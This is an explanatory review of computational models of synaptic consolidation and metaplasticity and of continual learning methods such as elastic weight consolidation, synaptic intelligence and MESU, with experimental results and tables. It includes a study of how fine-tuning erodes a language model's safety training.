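Here $u_k$ is the level in beaker $k$, $C_k$ is the beaker's cross-sectional area, and $g_{k,k+1}$ is the width of the tube to the next beaker. The first beaker has no left-hand neighbour, so its equation has only the second term, plus whatever new memories add or remove. The last beaker leaks slowly into a reservoir.

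They arrived at the right sizes in three steps:

1. With identical beakers and tubes, a disturbance spreads like heat along a metal bar, and the first level returns to normal as $1/\sqrt{t}$. But the number of beakers must grow as the square root of the lifetime, so a million memories would need on the order of a thousand beakers.
2. Merging beakers into larger ones, each twice the size of the one before, greatly reduces the number needed. Liquid now crosses the row too quickly, and the signal fades as $1/t$.
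3. Halving the width of each successive tube restores the $1/\sqrt{t}$ decay. Each beaker now responds about four times more slowly than the one before it, so ten beakers cover timescales up to about two million memories.

The liquid must flow both ways. Benna and Fusi also considered a version with independent fast and slow components, which together produce the same $1/\sqrt{t}$ decay. That version needs so many slow components that memory lifetime grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, and its starting signal is much weaker.

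The models compare as follows when $N$ is large:

| Synapse | Signal fades as | Lifetime grows as | Starting signal-to-noise ratio grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, fixed $q$ | Exponential | $\log N$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Two-state, $q$ set for longest life | Exponential | $\sqrt{N}$ | Does not grow |
| Cascade | About $1/t$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ |
| Connected beakers | $1/\sqrt{t}$ | $N/\log N$ | $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ |

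Benna and Fusi estimate the possible gain over earlier models at a factor of almost ten million for the roughly $10^{14}$ synapses of a human brain. The beakers also don't have to be unrealistically precise. In simulations, performance barely changed when the slower variables had fewer possible levels, and the slowest had only two.

The beakers also produce metaplasticity without a separate rule for it. In one simulation, a single weakening event that followed five strengthening events had a lasting effect. After 50 strengthening events, even two weakening events lowered the strength only briefly, because liquid flowed back from the fuller hidden beakers. The synapse had about the same strength just after weakening in both cases, so only the hidden levels could explain the difference.

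### How good could any synapse be?

The cascade and the beakers are two designs among countless possible ones. Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, proved limits for every synapse with two strengths and $M$ internal states, whatever the probabilities of moving between them. The starting signal-to-noise ratio can never exceed $\sqrt{N}$, and the lifetime can never exceed

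$$t_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,(M-1)}{e\,r}$$

A cascade with ten states per strength has $M = 20$. With 100,000 synapses, the limit is about 2,200 memories, roughly seven times what the cascade achieves. But synapses that approach this limit store new memories weakly. The best design for old memories is a simple chain whose two end states are very hard to leave, so few synapses change strength when a new memory is stored. The best design for new memories is equivalent to a two-state synapse that always flips, and it forgets almost at once. The cascade is a compromise that works tolerably well for memories of a wide range of ages.

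The beaker model's memory lifetime grows almost in proportion to $N$, which seems to break the limit. This is partly because the model has more than two strengths, so the proof does not strictly cover it, but mainly because it has an enormous number of states. Ten beakers with 40 levels each have $40^{10}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{16}$. A few interacting variables can therefore provide far more states than a cascade could include one by one.

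### Balanced updates and unrelated memories

All these calculations assume that strengthening and weakening cancel out on average, and the beaker model depends heavily on this balance. Suppose 50.5% of changes strengthen a synapse and 49.5% weaken it. Each change then has an average bias of 0.01, and if old changes fade as $1/\sqrt{t}$, a million of them add up to a shift of about 20, while random fluctuations are only about 4. The bias would push most synapses to their maximum strength, where they could store very little. Benna and Fusi found that their model tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, but its performance drops drastically when the changes are unbalanced. They suggest that homeostatic mechanisms maintain the balance in the brain, so the homeostatic kind of metaplasticity may be necessary for the consolidating kind to work.

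The cascade model tolerates imbalance better. When Fusi and colleagues tested it with up to 75% of events in one direction, memory lifetimes were shorter but still grew as a power of $N$. Adjusting the probabilities of moving to deeper states removed almost all of the loss.

The calculations also assume that memories are random and unrelated. Benna and Fusi argue that the brain may compress new information first, storing only what it doesn't already know. But even unrelated memories can cause related changes, because synapses on the same neuron share its activity. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes that the changes at such synapses are not independent, although the ideal observer approach assumes they are. A fully connected network of 10,000 neurons has about $10^8$ synapses, but Benna and Fusi predict that the number of memories grows with the number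 of neurons rather than the number of synapses. The problem is smaller when few neurons are active at once. There is some evidence that the benefits extend beyond random patterns. *Face familiarity detection with complex synapses* (Li, Stefanini and colleagues, 2023) reports that a memory system with complex synapses can recognise a large number of faces.

Trained deep networks violate both assumptions, and Zenke and Laborieux suggest that this may be why early attempts to use the cascade model in them had limited success. Gradient descent reaches a solution by making unbalanced updates. If a weight starts at 0.1 and a value of 0.5 minimizes the loss, most updates will push the weight upward until it reaches 0.5. A synapse designed for balanced noise would resist this useful trend or slowly undo it.

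The updates are also far from independent. Photographs of different cats share many features, so learning from each one changes many of the same weights in the same directions. Backpropagation also correlates updates across weights, because it uses the same error at a unit to calculate the updates to all the weights entering that unit. Removing these correlations would undermine learning, because a network recognises new cats by learning what the old ones have in common.

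The theory also defines memory differently from deep learning. Its ideal-observer measure is the number of synapses that still match an old pattern, with every synapse counted equally. A deep network has kept an old skill if its loss on the old task is still low, and some weights affect that loss much more than others. A long memory lifetime in the theory therefore does not guarantee less catastrophic forgetting, although modified versions of both models have reduced it in some networks.

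### Evidence for hidden states

The two-strength assumption has some experimental support. *STDP in a Bistable Synapse Model Based on CaMKII* describes recordings in which single hippocampal synapses changed strength in all-or-none steps. But Lahiri and Ganguli also cite an experiment that found graded changes, so the question remains open. The case for hidden states does not depend on the answer, because the beaker model allows many strengths.

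The clearest evidence would be two synapses of equal strength that respond differently to the same stimulus because of their different histories. Wiegert, Pulin and colleagues (2018), in *The fate of hippocampal synapses depends on the sequence of plasticity-inducing events*, came close in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. They used light to induce LTP at individual synapses. A day later, the strength of the synapses and the size of their spines had returned to their starting levels. Attempts to induce LTD then worked at only 6 of 18 of these synapses, compared with 28 of 40 that had no earlier treatment.

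Neither the synapses' starting strength nor extra firing by the receiving neurons explained the difference. Something in or around each synapse had retained a trace of the earlier LTP. This is closer to the beaker model, where the first level can return to normal while deeper levels stay raised, than to the cascade model, where a synapse stays strong as it becomes resistant. But when LTD did succeed after LTP, the trace did not help the spines survive, and they lasted about as long as spines that had undergone only LTD.

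Another hippocampal study, *Differential sensitivity of three forms of hippocampal synaptic potentiation to depotentiation*, distinguished three forms of synaptic strengthening. Low-frequency stimulation quickly reversed the first, partly reversed the second and had no effect on the third. Evidently, some changes to synapses are easier to undo than others. But the three forms may be separate chemical processes, and the study does not show that a synapse moves from one form to the next, as the cascade model requires.

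Evidence from behaviour is less direct. Nguyen-Vu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *A saturation hypothesis to explain both enhanced and impaired learning*, studied mice with a mutation that makes LTD easier to induce in the cerebellum, a region involved in controlling movement. The mice had to learn to increase a reflex that moves the eyes to keep vision steady when the head turns. The mutant mice learned this less well than normal mice. But after half an hour of training to decrease the reflex, they learned to increase it better than normal mice given the same training. In normal mice, the earlier training impaired learning to increase the reflex.

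A two-state synapse could not reproduce this pattern with any choice of probabilities. A chain of hidden states could, because the mutant mice's synapses would start too deep in the weak states, and the training would bring them back to states where LTD could weaken them. In normal mice, the same training would push synapses too deep into the strong states. But a model in which every state had a different, visible strength also worked, provided that the end states were hard to leave. *Systemic pharmacological suppression of neural activity reverses learning impairment*, a later study of mice with a mutation that causes fragile X syndrome in humans, allows another explanation, in which earlier activity raises the threshold for plasticity. The behaviour is therefore stronger evidence for some kind of metaplasticity than for hidden states.

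The evidence from sensory deprivation is also inconclusive. Fusi and colleagues predicted that deprivation would make synapses more plastic. If that means easier to change in both directions, the prediction does not match the visual cortex of rats kept in darkness, where LTP increased but LTD decreased. A sliding threshold explains that result better.

None of these experiments measured how a synapse behaves over the wide range of timescales that gives the models their long memory lifetimes. Benna and Fusi proposed measuring this by applying about 1,000 brief LTP and LTD treatments to a synapse in random order and tracking how long its strength stays correlated with earlier values. In their model, the correlation falls in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time, while in models that forget faster it drops much more steeply. Keeping LTP and LTD balanced throughout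 would be difficult, since calibrating them could take as long as the experiment itself.

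## Protecting the weights that earlier tasks depend on

In the cascade and beaker models, a synapse becomes harder to change because of its own history, whether or not an important memory depends on it. By contrast, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much a network's performance on a task it has learned depends on each weight, then holds the important weights near their current values while the network learns something else. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC, which researchers still use as a standard point of comparison.

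### How elastic weight consolidation works

EWC changes only the loss. While the network trains on a new task, gradient descent lowers

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the old task, $\Omega_i$ is its importance, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for more important weights.

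Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, with importances of 10 and 0.1. The new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, which is lowest when both weights are zero. With $\lambda = 1$, each weight settles where the two pulls balance, at $\theta_i = \Omega_i/(1+\Omega_i)$. If the old task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-1)^2$, the results are:

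| Penalty | Final weights | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Importances of 10 and 0.1 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Equal importances of 5.05 | 0.83 and 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The equal penalty has the same total stiffness but does worse on both tasks, because it restricts changes to a weight that the old task barely depends on.

In this example the penalty is identical to the old task's loss, so EWC reaches the same weights as joint training. In a real network it is only an approximation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive from probability theory. They treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Bayes' rule then splits the problem in two:

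$$\log p(\theta \mid \text{old and new data}) = \log p(\text{new data} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \text{old data}) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second contains everything the network needs to retain about the old task. EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value. A narrow curve means that the old data leave little freedom in that weight, so its spring is stiff. A quantity called the Fisher information measures how narrow the curve is:

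$$\Omega_i = \text{average over old inputs } x \text{ of } \sum_y p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

For each old input, the Fisher information averages the squared slope of the log probability over every possible answer $y$, weighting each answer by the probability the network gives it. The slope is how fast the log probability changes with the weight. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher information equals the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from the minimum. Unlike direct measures of curvature, it needs only the slopes that backpropagation provides.

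EWC treats each weight separately, which keeps computation low but ignores the combined effect of changing several weights. If one weight can rise harmlessly as long as another falls, EWC still penalises both changes.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues present EWC as an artificial version of synaptic consolidation. They argue that the neocortex stores each skill in synapses that then become less plastic, and cite as evidence the experiments on long-lasting dendritic spines and on erasing recently strengthened spines with light. They also suggest that EWC's success is initial evidence that this kind of consolidation may be fundamental to memory in the brain.

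### Measuring importance during learning

EWC has to process old data again at the end of each task to calculate the Fisher information. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, wanted a measure that each connection could build up as it learned. Whenever a weight moves, it changes the loss by roughly its slope times the distance moved. Synaptic intelligence adds up these contributions during training:

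$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(t)\,\Delta\theta_i(t), \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{D_i^2+\xi}$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the slope at step $t$, $\Delta\theta_i(t)$ is the change in the weight at that step, and $D_i$ is the net distance the weight moved during the task. The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The penalty is $c\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$, where $c$ sets its strength.

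If both weights in the earlier example started at 0, learning the old task lowered its loss by 5.05, with 5 coming from the first weight and 0.05 from the second. Each weight moved a distance of 1, so their importances are 5 and 0.05. This penalty has no factor of ½, so with $c = 1$ the springs are as stiff as those of EWC. The two measures match here because the loss has the same curvature all along the path. In a deep network the curvature varies, and they can differ. Training on small random batches also adds noise that usually makes synaptic intelligence overestimate importance, so $c$ typically has to be below 1.

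A synapse could more plausibly compute this sum than the Fisher information. The sum needs only the connection's slope and its latest change, both of which are available during learning. The Fisher information requires another pass through old data and, in its exact form, a slope for every possible answer. However, synaptic intelligence gets its slopes from backpropagation, which most neuroscientists doubt the brain can carry out in its standard form. Zenke and colleagues do not claim that real synapses work this way.

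A third measure, memory aware synapses (MAS), estimates how much the overall size of the network's output changes when a weight changes, which does not require the correct answers.

EWC and synaptic intelligence both fix the old values and importances at the task boundary, the moment training switches from one task to the next, so both methods require that boundary to be known. According to *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024), EWC keeps a separate penalty for each old task, while synaptic intelligence and MAS combine the importances into one. Researchers have disputed how EWC should treat more than two tasks. Ferenc Huszár published a note on the problem in 2018, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that their penalty was "empirically valid". A later version, online EWC, keeps one running total in which older importances gradually fade.

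### The original tests

Permuted MNIST creates new tasks from the handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random way, with a different shuffle for each task. All the tasks are therefore equally hard. Earlier methods had achieved reasonable results on sequences of only two tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared three training methods on three permuted tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the first task. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network retained the old tasks and learned the new ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on permuted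 digits but slightly impairs new learning. They also tested it on rotated digits.

Zenke and colleagues trained a larger network, with two hidden layers of 2,000 units, on ten permuted tasks using synaptic intelligence. Its average accuracy was slightly below that of a network trained on all the tasks jointly and about the same as that of a network trained with EWC. On split-MNIST, a network with synaptic intelligence lost little accuracy on the earlier pairs of digits.

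They then trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, followed by five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Synaptic intelligence improved accuracy on every task except the last. When they instead split CIFAR-10 in half, synaptic intelligence also raised accuracy on the second half by about 4.5%, so protecting old weights does not always impair new learning.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC on Atari video games. Each agent learned ten games from a pool of 19, returning to each game several times. Scores on each game ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games, but they scored less than ten separate networks would have. Besides the EWC penalty, these agents had a system for recognising the current game, some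 parameters reserved for each game, and short-term replay of recent experience.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested the importance estimates that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) derives from Fisher information by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise aimed mainly at weights with low Fisher information did less harm than equal noise on all weights, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to changes that should have been completely harmless according to the Fisher information did as much damage as the noise aimed at low-importance weights. EWC evidently treats some weights as safer to change than they are.

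### Telling apart classes from different tasks

In the split-MNIST and CIFAR tests above, the network knew which task each image belonged to, a setting known as task-incremental learning. In permuted MNIST, every task had the same ten possible answers, so the network never had to tell apart classes from different tasks. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes it has ever learned. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, tested the methods in this harder setting without storing any old images. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 equally among 5, 10 or 20 tasks and measured accuracy on all of them at the end:

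| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 17.80% | 10.62% | 5.48% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 13.10% | 9.91% | 7.98% |
| MAS | 29.45% | 23.41% | 13.24% |
| EWC-DR (Liu and Chang's version) | 46.89% | 29.41% | 18.00% |

A network that recognised every image from the last task and none from earlier ones would score 20%, 10% and 5%. EWC and synaptic intelligence do little better than this, and sometimes worse.

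Better estimates of each weight's importance can solve only part of the problem. If a network first learns to tell zeros from ones, and later twos from threes, its loss never measures how well it tells a zero from a two. Joint training includes that comparison, but EWC would not add it even if it preserved the first loss perfectly.

### What the importance scores measure

Liu and Chang point out that EWC may also give almost no protection to the weights behind a network's most confident correct answers. Many versions of EWC replace the exact Fisher information with the "empirical" Fisher, which uses the squared slope for the correct answer only. At the output, this slope depends on the gap between the probability assigned to that answer and 1. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, the squared gap is 0.16. At 99% it is 0.0001, or 1,600 times smaller.

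The exact calculation reduces this problem. With two possible answers and 99% confidence in the correct one, the wrong answer has a probability of 1% but a squared slope of about 0.98. Weighting each answer's squared slope by its probability gives about 0.0099, roughly 100 times the empirical value.

Researchers often don't report which version they used. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them in the task-incremental setting. On split-MNIST, the best result for every version was about 99%, compared with 85.41% without EWC. On CIFAR-10, divided into five pairs of classes, they differed slightly more:

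| Fisher calculation | Final accuracy on split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| No EWC | 69.53% |
| Exact, all old training images | 84.91% |
| Exact, 500 old images | 84.57% |
| One answer per image, drawn from the network's own probabilities | 83.77% |
| Correct answer only (empirical) | 83.28% |
| Empirical, with slopes added up over a batch before squaring | 83.38% |

The gain from using any of these versions is much larger than the differences between them. The exact calculation scores 1.6 percentage points higher than the empirical one, with standard errors of about 0.7 on each score. Choosing the wrong $\lambda$ is a bigger risk, because the batch version on split-MNIST needs a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact version does. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that calculated the Fisher information differently could make EWC look much worse than it is.

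This may have affected Liu and Chang's comparison. They built their experiments on PyCIL, a library that, according to van de Ven, uses the batch version. If they kept that default, some of the low EWC scores may come from the implementation. Their correction, EWC-DR, reverses the signs of the network's output scores when calculating importance, so that a confident correct answer produces a large slope. It outperformed EWC in every setting they tried. They also found that MAS can protect the wrong weights. A strongly negative score for an incorrect class has almost no effect on the final answer, but MAS treats the weights that produce it as important.

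Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, explains the weakness more generally. The empirical Fisher penalty comes from trying to keep the loss on each old example unchanged, using a linear approximation of that loss. The loss is steep for examples with large errors, so those examples dominate the penalty. In a small network trained with 5% of its labels deliberately wrong, the mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance.

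Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its slope at the output, which cuts the mislabelled share to about 5%. In a test that used separate data to choose $\lambda$, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a harder image benchmark, by 2.00 percentage points over EWC. It made little difference on a set of language tasks.

*Fishers for Free* (2025) replaces the Fisher information with a less principled measure, a running record of squared slopes that some training algorithms already keep. In three continual learning tests, this record did slightly better than the Fisher information, and both did much better than protecting all weights equally. Selective protection clearly matters, but it does not seem to require an exact measure of curvature.

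### Tests on language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used EWC while training a language model with two billion parameters on Lithuanian web text. They did not have the model's original training data, so they estimated the weights' importance from MMLU, a set of academic test questions. Without EWC, average accuracy on seven benchmarks dropped sharply. EWC reduced the drop in English on all seven and improved Lithuanian results on five. With $\lambda$ above $10^6$, the model kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems, which the Lithuanian text did not teach, but with $\lambda$ above $10^{11}$ it hardly changed.

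The importance estimates came from MMLU, which was also one of the seven benchmarks. Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with other methods or with an equal penalty on every weight, so their results do not show how much the importance estimates contributed.

EWC compares less favourably with other methods. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EWC reduced forgetting only by severely limiting new learning. Using the Fisher information to choose training data led to less forgetting and more new learning. Liu and Chang also tested EWC on a model that answers questions about images. With EWC, the model's accuracy on the first task fell from 67.89% to 18.70% after training on three more tasks. With EWC-DR, it fell to 33.61%.

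Fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular use, can make a language model forget its training to refuse harmful requests. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated this as catastrophic forgetting. They gave the language model LLaMA2-7B safety training with 10,000 example prompts, then fine-tuned it on harmless data for one of three tasks. In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of harmful test prompts that produced an unsafe response, and "task" is the percentage of test problems the model got right:

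| Method | Maths: harmful / task | Sentiment: harmful / task | Code: harmful / task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC left the model unsafe after maths training and cut its coding score by more than half. Dark experience replay did much better, but it reuses 250 to 500 stored safety examples during fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting is a fairer comparison because, like EWC, it stores no old examples. It penalises changes in the activity of the model's last hidden layer rather than in its weights. It kept the model much safer after maths training and preserved most of its coding ability.

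When 20% of the maths fine-tuning data was harmful, that method's rate of unsafe responses rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for dark experience replay. Alssum and colleagues did not test EWC on harmful data.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that restricting weights alone does not reliably preserve safety, and proposes restricting activity as well. Researchers still use EWC for related problems. *Act on What You See* (2026) applies it to a robot navigation model that first learns to behave well around people. EWC protects this behaviour while the model learns to slow down or stop before collisions.

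### What biology contributed

Kirkpatrick and colleagues and *Fishers for Free* both found that protecting weights according to their importance worked better than protecting them all equally, which is reasonable causal evidence for selective protection. But the formulas come from statistics and calculus, and other researchers had used quadratic penalties in place of old data in small models as early as 2002. The spine experiments behind EWC's biological claim did not test whether a synapse becomes more stable the more an old skill depends on it.

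Some of the biology that Kirkpatrick and colleagues cited suggests a different strategy from EWC. *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference* describes one such study, published by Cichon and Gan in 2015. When mice learned two motor tasks, spines grew on separate branches of neurons in the motor cortex. This localised growth depended on a particular type of inhibitory neuron. Keeping tasks on separate branches could prevent interference without measuring the importance of any synapse. The standard networks used with EWC have neither branches nor such inhibitory neurons, but EWC's penalty on changing old weights did lead very different tasks to use different weights in a network's early layers.

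Synaptic intelligence borrows somewhat more. Each connection stores its current strength, an earlier reference strength and its importance, much as complex synapses have hidden variables. But the reference strength and accumulated importance change only at task boundaries and, unlike the levels in Benna and Fusi's beakers, do not interact over many timescales.

The comparison may be more useful as a source of hypotheses about the brain. Kirkpatrick and colleagues connect EWC to a proposal that synapses store information about how uncertain their strengths are. That proposal is based partly on evidence that synapses with more variable responses change more easily. If the brain uses something like EWC, synapses with steady responses should matter more to old skills and change less during new learning.

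In *Dissecting the Factors of Metaplasticity with Meta-Continual Learning* (Cosyne, 2022), Lui and Neftci used training to determine what should control plasticity. They combined four factors for each connection: the size of its weight, the activity of the receiving unit, the gradient, and the curvature of the loss (the Hessian). They adjusted the influence of each factor to maximise the accuracy a network retained across a series of tasks from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

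Weight size and activity contributed most, while the gradient and Hessian were unimportant. The learned rule retained up to 39.3% more accuracy than other continual learning methods. Networks with fixed plasticity did not overcome catastrophic forgetting.

This result seems to conflict with the success of EWC, whose importance scores come from squared gradients and approximate curvature. The two findings may be compatible if the gradient in Lui and Neftci's rule came from the current task, since EWC uses gradients from old ones. Their rule was also a simple weighted sum, tested on one dataset, so it could have missed properties that matter only in combination. But a synapse could respond to its own strength and the receiving neuron's activity without backpropagation, so these two properties are more plausible controls on plasticity in the brain than the Fisher information.

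## Learning rules in which each weight adjusts its own plasticity

EWC and synaptic intelligence add a penalty to the loss and revise it at each task boundary. Another group of methods leaves the loss alone and changes how far each weight moves at every training step, using a record that the weight carries with it. In simplified form,

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,p_i\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the current loss and $p_i$ is the weight's own plasticity, which falls as evidence builds up that the weight matters. Because the record changes at every step, a method of this kind does not have to know when one task ends and the next begins.

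This protection is weaker than EWC's in one respect, because a low $p_i$ only slows a weight's movement, while EWC's penalty pulls the weight back toward its old value. If the new task keeps moving the weights in the same direction, a weight with a plasticity of 0.01 moves as far in 1,000 steps as an ordinary weight does in 10. The old task is safe only if changes to more plastic weights solve the new task first, because the slopes then shrink and the protected weights stop moving.

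### Hidden values behind a visible weight

Benna and Fusi's connected beakers already contain such a record in their hidden levels, and the level in the first beaker can serve as the weight. In 2018 Kaplanis and colleagues used this synapse model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* (Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues, 2021) reports that this worked on a simple continual learning problem related to Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

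When Laborieux and colleagues applied the beaker rule directly to their image-recognition networks, it did not produce proper memory effects. They attribute this to correlations between successive updates. A reviewer of their paper suggested a simpler cause, that the slowest beaker may have responded too quickly to hold information across all the tasks.

They had more success with a simpler record that binarised networks already contain. These networks save memory and computation by restricting every weight to +1 or −1. Gradient descent cannot make small changes to such a weight, so training applies them to a real-valued number stored for each weight, called the hidden weight. The network uses only the hidden weight's sign. Hidden weights of 0.2 and 3 both give a weight of +1, but the second must change much more before its sign flips.

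Laborieux and colleagues made large hidden weights harder to push back as well. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The network computes its answers and its loss with the binary weights.
2. Backpropagation finds the slopes, and Adam, a standard training algorithm, turns them into a proposed change for each hidden weight $W_i$.
3. If the change would move $W_i$ away from zero, it goes through in full.
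4. If the change would move $W_i$ towards zero, the algorithm first multiplies it by $1-\tanh^2(m W_i)$.

The number $m$ sets the strength of the protection. At the value that worked best, $m = 1.35$, resistance builds up quickly:

| Size of hidden weight | Share of an opposing change that goes through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.12% |

This helps only if large hidden weights belong to important connections. A small example shows why they tend to. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}k(w-w^*)^2$, where $k$ is its curvature, $w^*$ is the ideal value, and the weight $w$ can only be +1 or −1. If $w^* = 3$, the slope at $w = +1$ is $-2k$. The weight cannot go any higher, so the slope stays at $-2k$ and the hidden weight keeps growing. Flipping the weight to −1 would raise the loss by $6k$. If $w^* = 1.5$, the hidden weight grows a quarter as fast, and flipping the weight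 would raise the loss by $3k$. If $w^* = 0.3$, gradient descent lowers the hidden weight when $w = +1$ and raises it when $w = -1$, so the hidden weight stays near zero. Flipping the weight from +1 to −1 would then raise the loss by $0.6k$.

Laborieux and colleagues prove a general version of this relation for simple losses of the same kind. In a network trained on MNIST, they also found that flipping the weights with the largest hidden values hurt performance the most. In an ordinary network, a weight's size does not show its importance in this way, because the weight stops moving once it reaches its best value, which may be small. When they applied the same rule to ordinary weights, the network could not keep more than three tasks above 90% accuracy.

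Their main test used six permuted versions of MNIST and a network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units:

| Training method | Final accuracy on first task | Final accuracy on sixth task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.2% | 97.4% |
| Random amounts of protection | 29.0% | 96.8% |
| Learning rate divided by ten at each new task | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| EWC | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Hidden-weight rule | 96.9% | 97.3% |

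The two controls in the middle rows make this stronger evidence than most comparisons with plain training. Slowing all the weights equally preserves a good deal, while protecting randomly chosen weights preserves little. The rule preserves more than either control because it selects the right weights to protect.

With ten tasks, the advantage shifts to EWC, especially in smaller networks. The hidden-weight rule cannot release a connection, so a full network keeps its first tasks and learns the last ones badly. Laborieux and colleagues addressed this with a modified beaker model, in which the size of the hidden values regulates the flow between them. That version learned the tenth task best, but its performance on the earliest tasks declined.

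Because the method does not need task boundaries, the researchers could also divide Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, into 60 batches of 1,000 images and train on one batch at a time without returning to earlier ones. The protected network matched an unprotected one trained on the whole set. However, every batch contained all ten kinds of clothing, so the data changed much less than if the network had seen all the shoes first and then all the shirts.

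Hidden weights were in use long before anyone compared them with synapses. A peer reviewer of Laborieux and colleagues' paper objected that the first version of its abstract presented the connection with metaplasticity as a finding, when it was an intuitive interpretation of an existing variable. The reviewer also thought the paper moved too quickly from neuroscience to the algorithm. Laborieux and colleagues rewrote the abstract to say that they "interpret" hidden weights this way, and agreed that these weights are not metaplastic until someone modifies the training rule. They also explained that they chose the resistance curve to imitate the cascade model.

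The exact curve seems to matter little. A version with full plasticity up to a threshold and none beyond it performed only modestly worse. Another reviewer pointed out that the model is less similar to the cascade than to a simple chain of states with a two-valued output, which theorists had studied since at least 1986. A deep cascade synapse can flip in a single event, but a hidden weight has to return to zero first.

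### Uncertainty as a learning rate

A network that never frees its weights to change eventually cannot learn. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic remembering in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*. To prevent it, their method, Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), lets old evidence fade.

MESU stores two numbers for each weight: a mean $\mu$, which is the best estimate of its value, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it draws a random value for the weight, $\mu + \epsilon\sigma$, where $\epsilon$ is noise that averages zero. Backpropagation gives the slope $g$ at that value. Averaging over several draws, MESU then changes both numbers:

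$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2\,\overline{g} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_0^2}\,(\mu_0-\mu)$$

$$\Delta\sigma = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\overline{g\,\epsilon} + \frac{\sigma}{2N\sigma_0^2}\,(\sigma_0^2-\sigma^2)$$

The bars mark averages. $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the values assumed before any learning, and the memory window $N$ is the number of recent batches or tasks that the network should remember.

In the first equation, $\sigma^2$ replaces the learning rate. With a slope of 2, a weight whose $\sigma$ is 0.1 moves by 0.02, and one whose $\sigma$ is 0.01 moves by 0.0002.

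The second equation determines which weights become certain. If the loss curves sharply around a weight, noise that raises the weight also raises the slope, so the product $g\epsilon$ is positive on average and $\sigma$ shrinks. If the weight makes no difference to the loss, the product averages zero and $\sigma$ does not shrink. MESU therefore measures curvature, much as EWC does with the Fisher information, but continuously.

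The terms containing $N$ cause the forgetting. Ideally, each new batch would push the oldest one out of the window, and the network would subtract what it had learned from the oldest batch. The network no longer has that batch, so Bonnet and colleagues assume that every batch in the window contributed equally and remove $1/N$ of the accumulated evidence. They acknowledge that real tasks differ in size and difficulty. Removing this evidence makes both numbers drift slowly back towards $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$.

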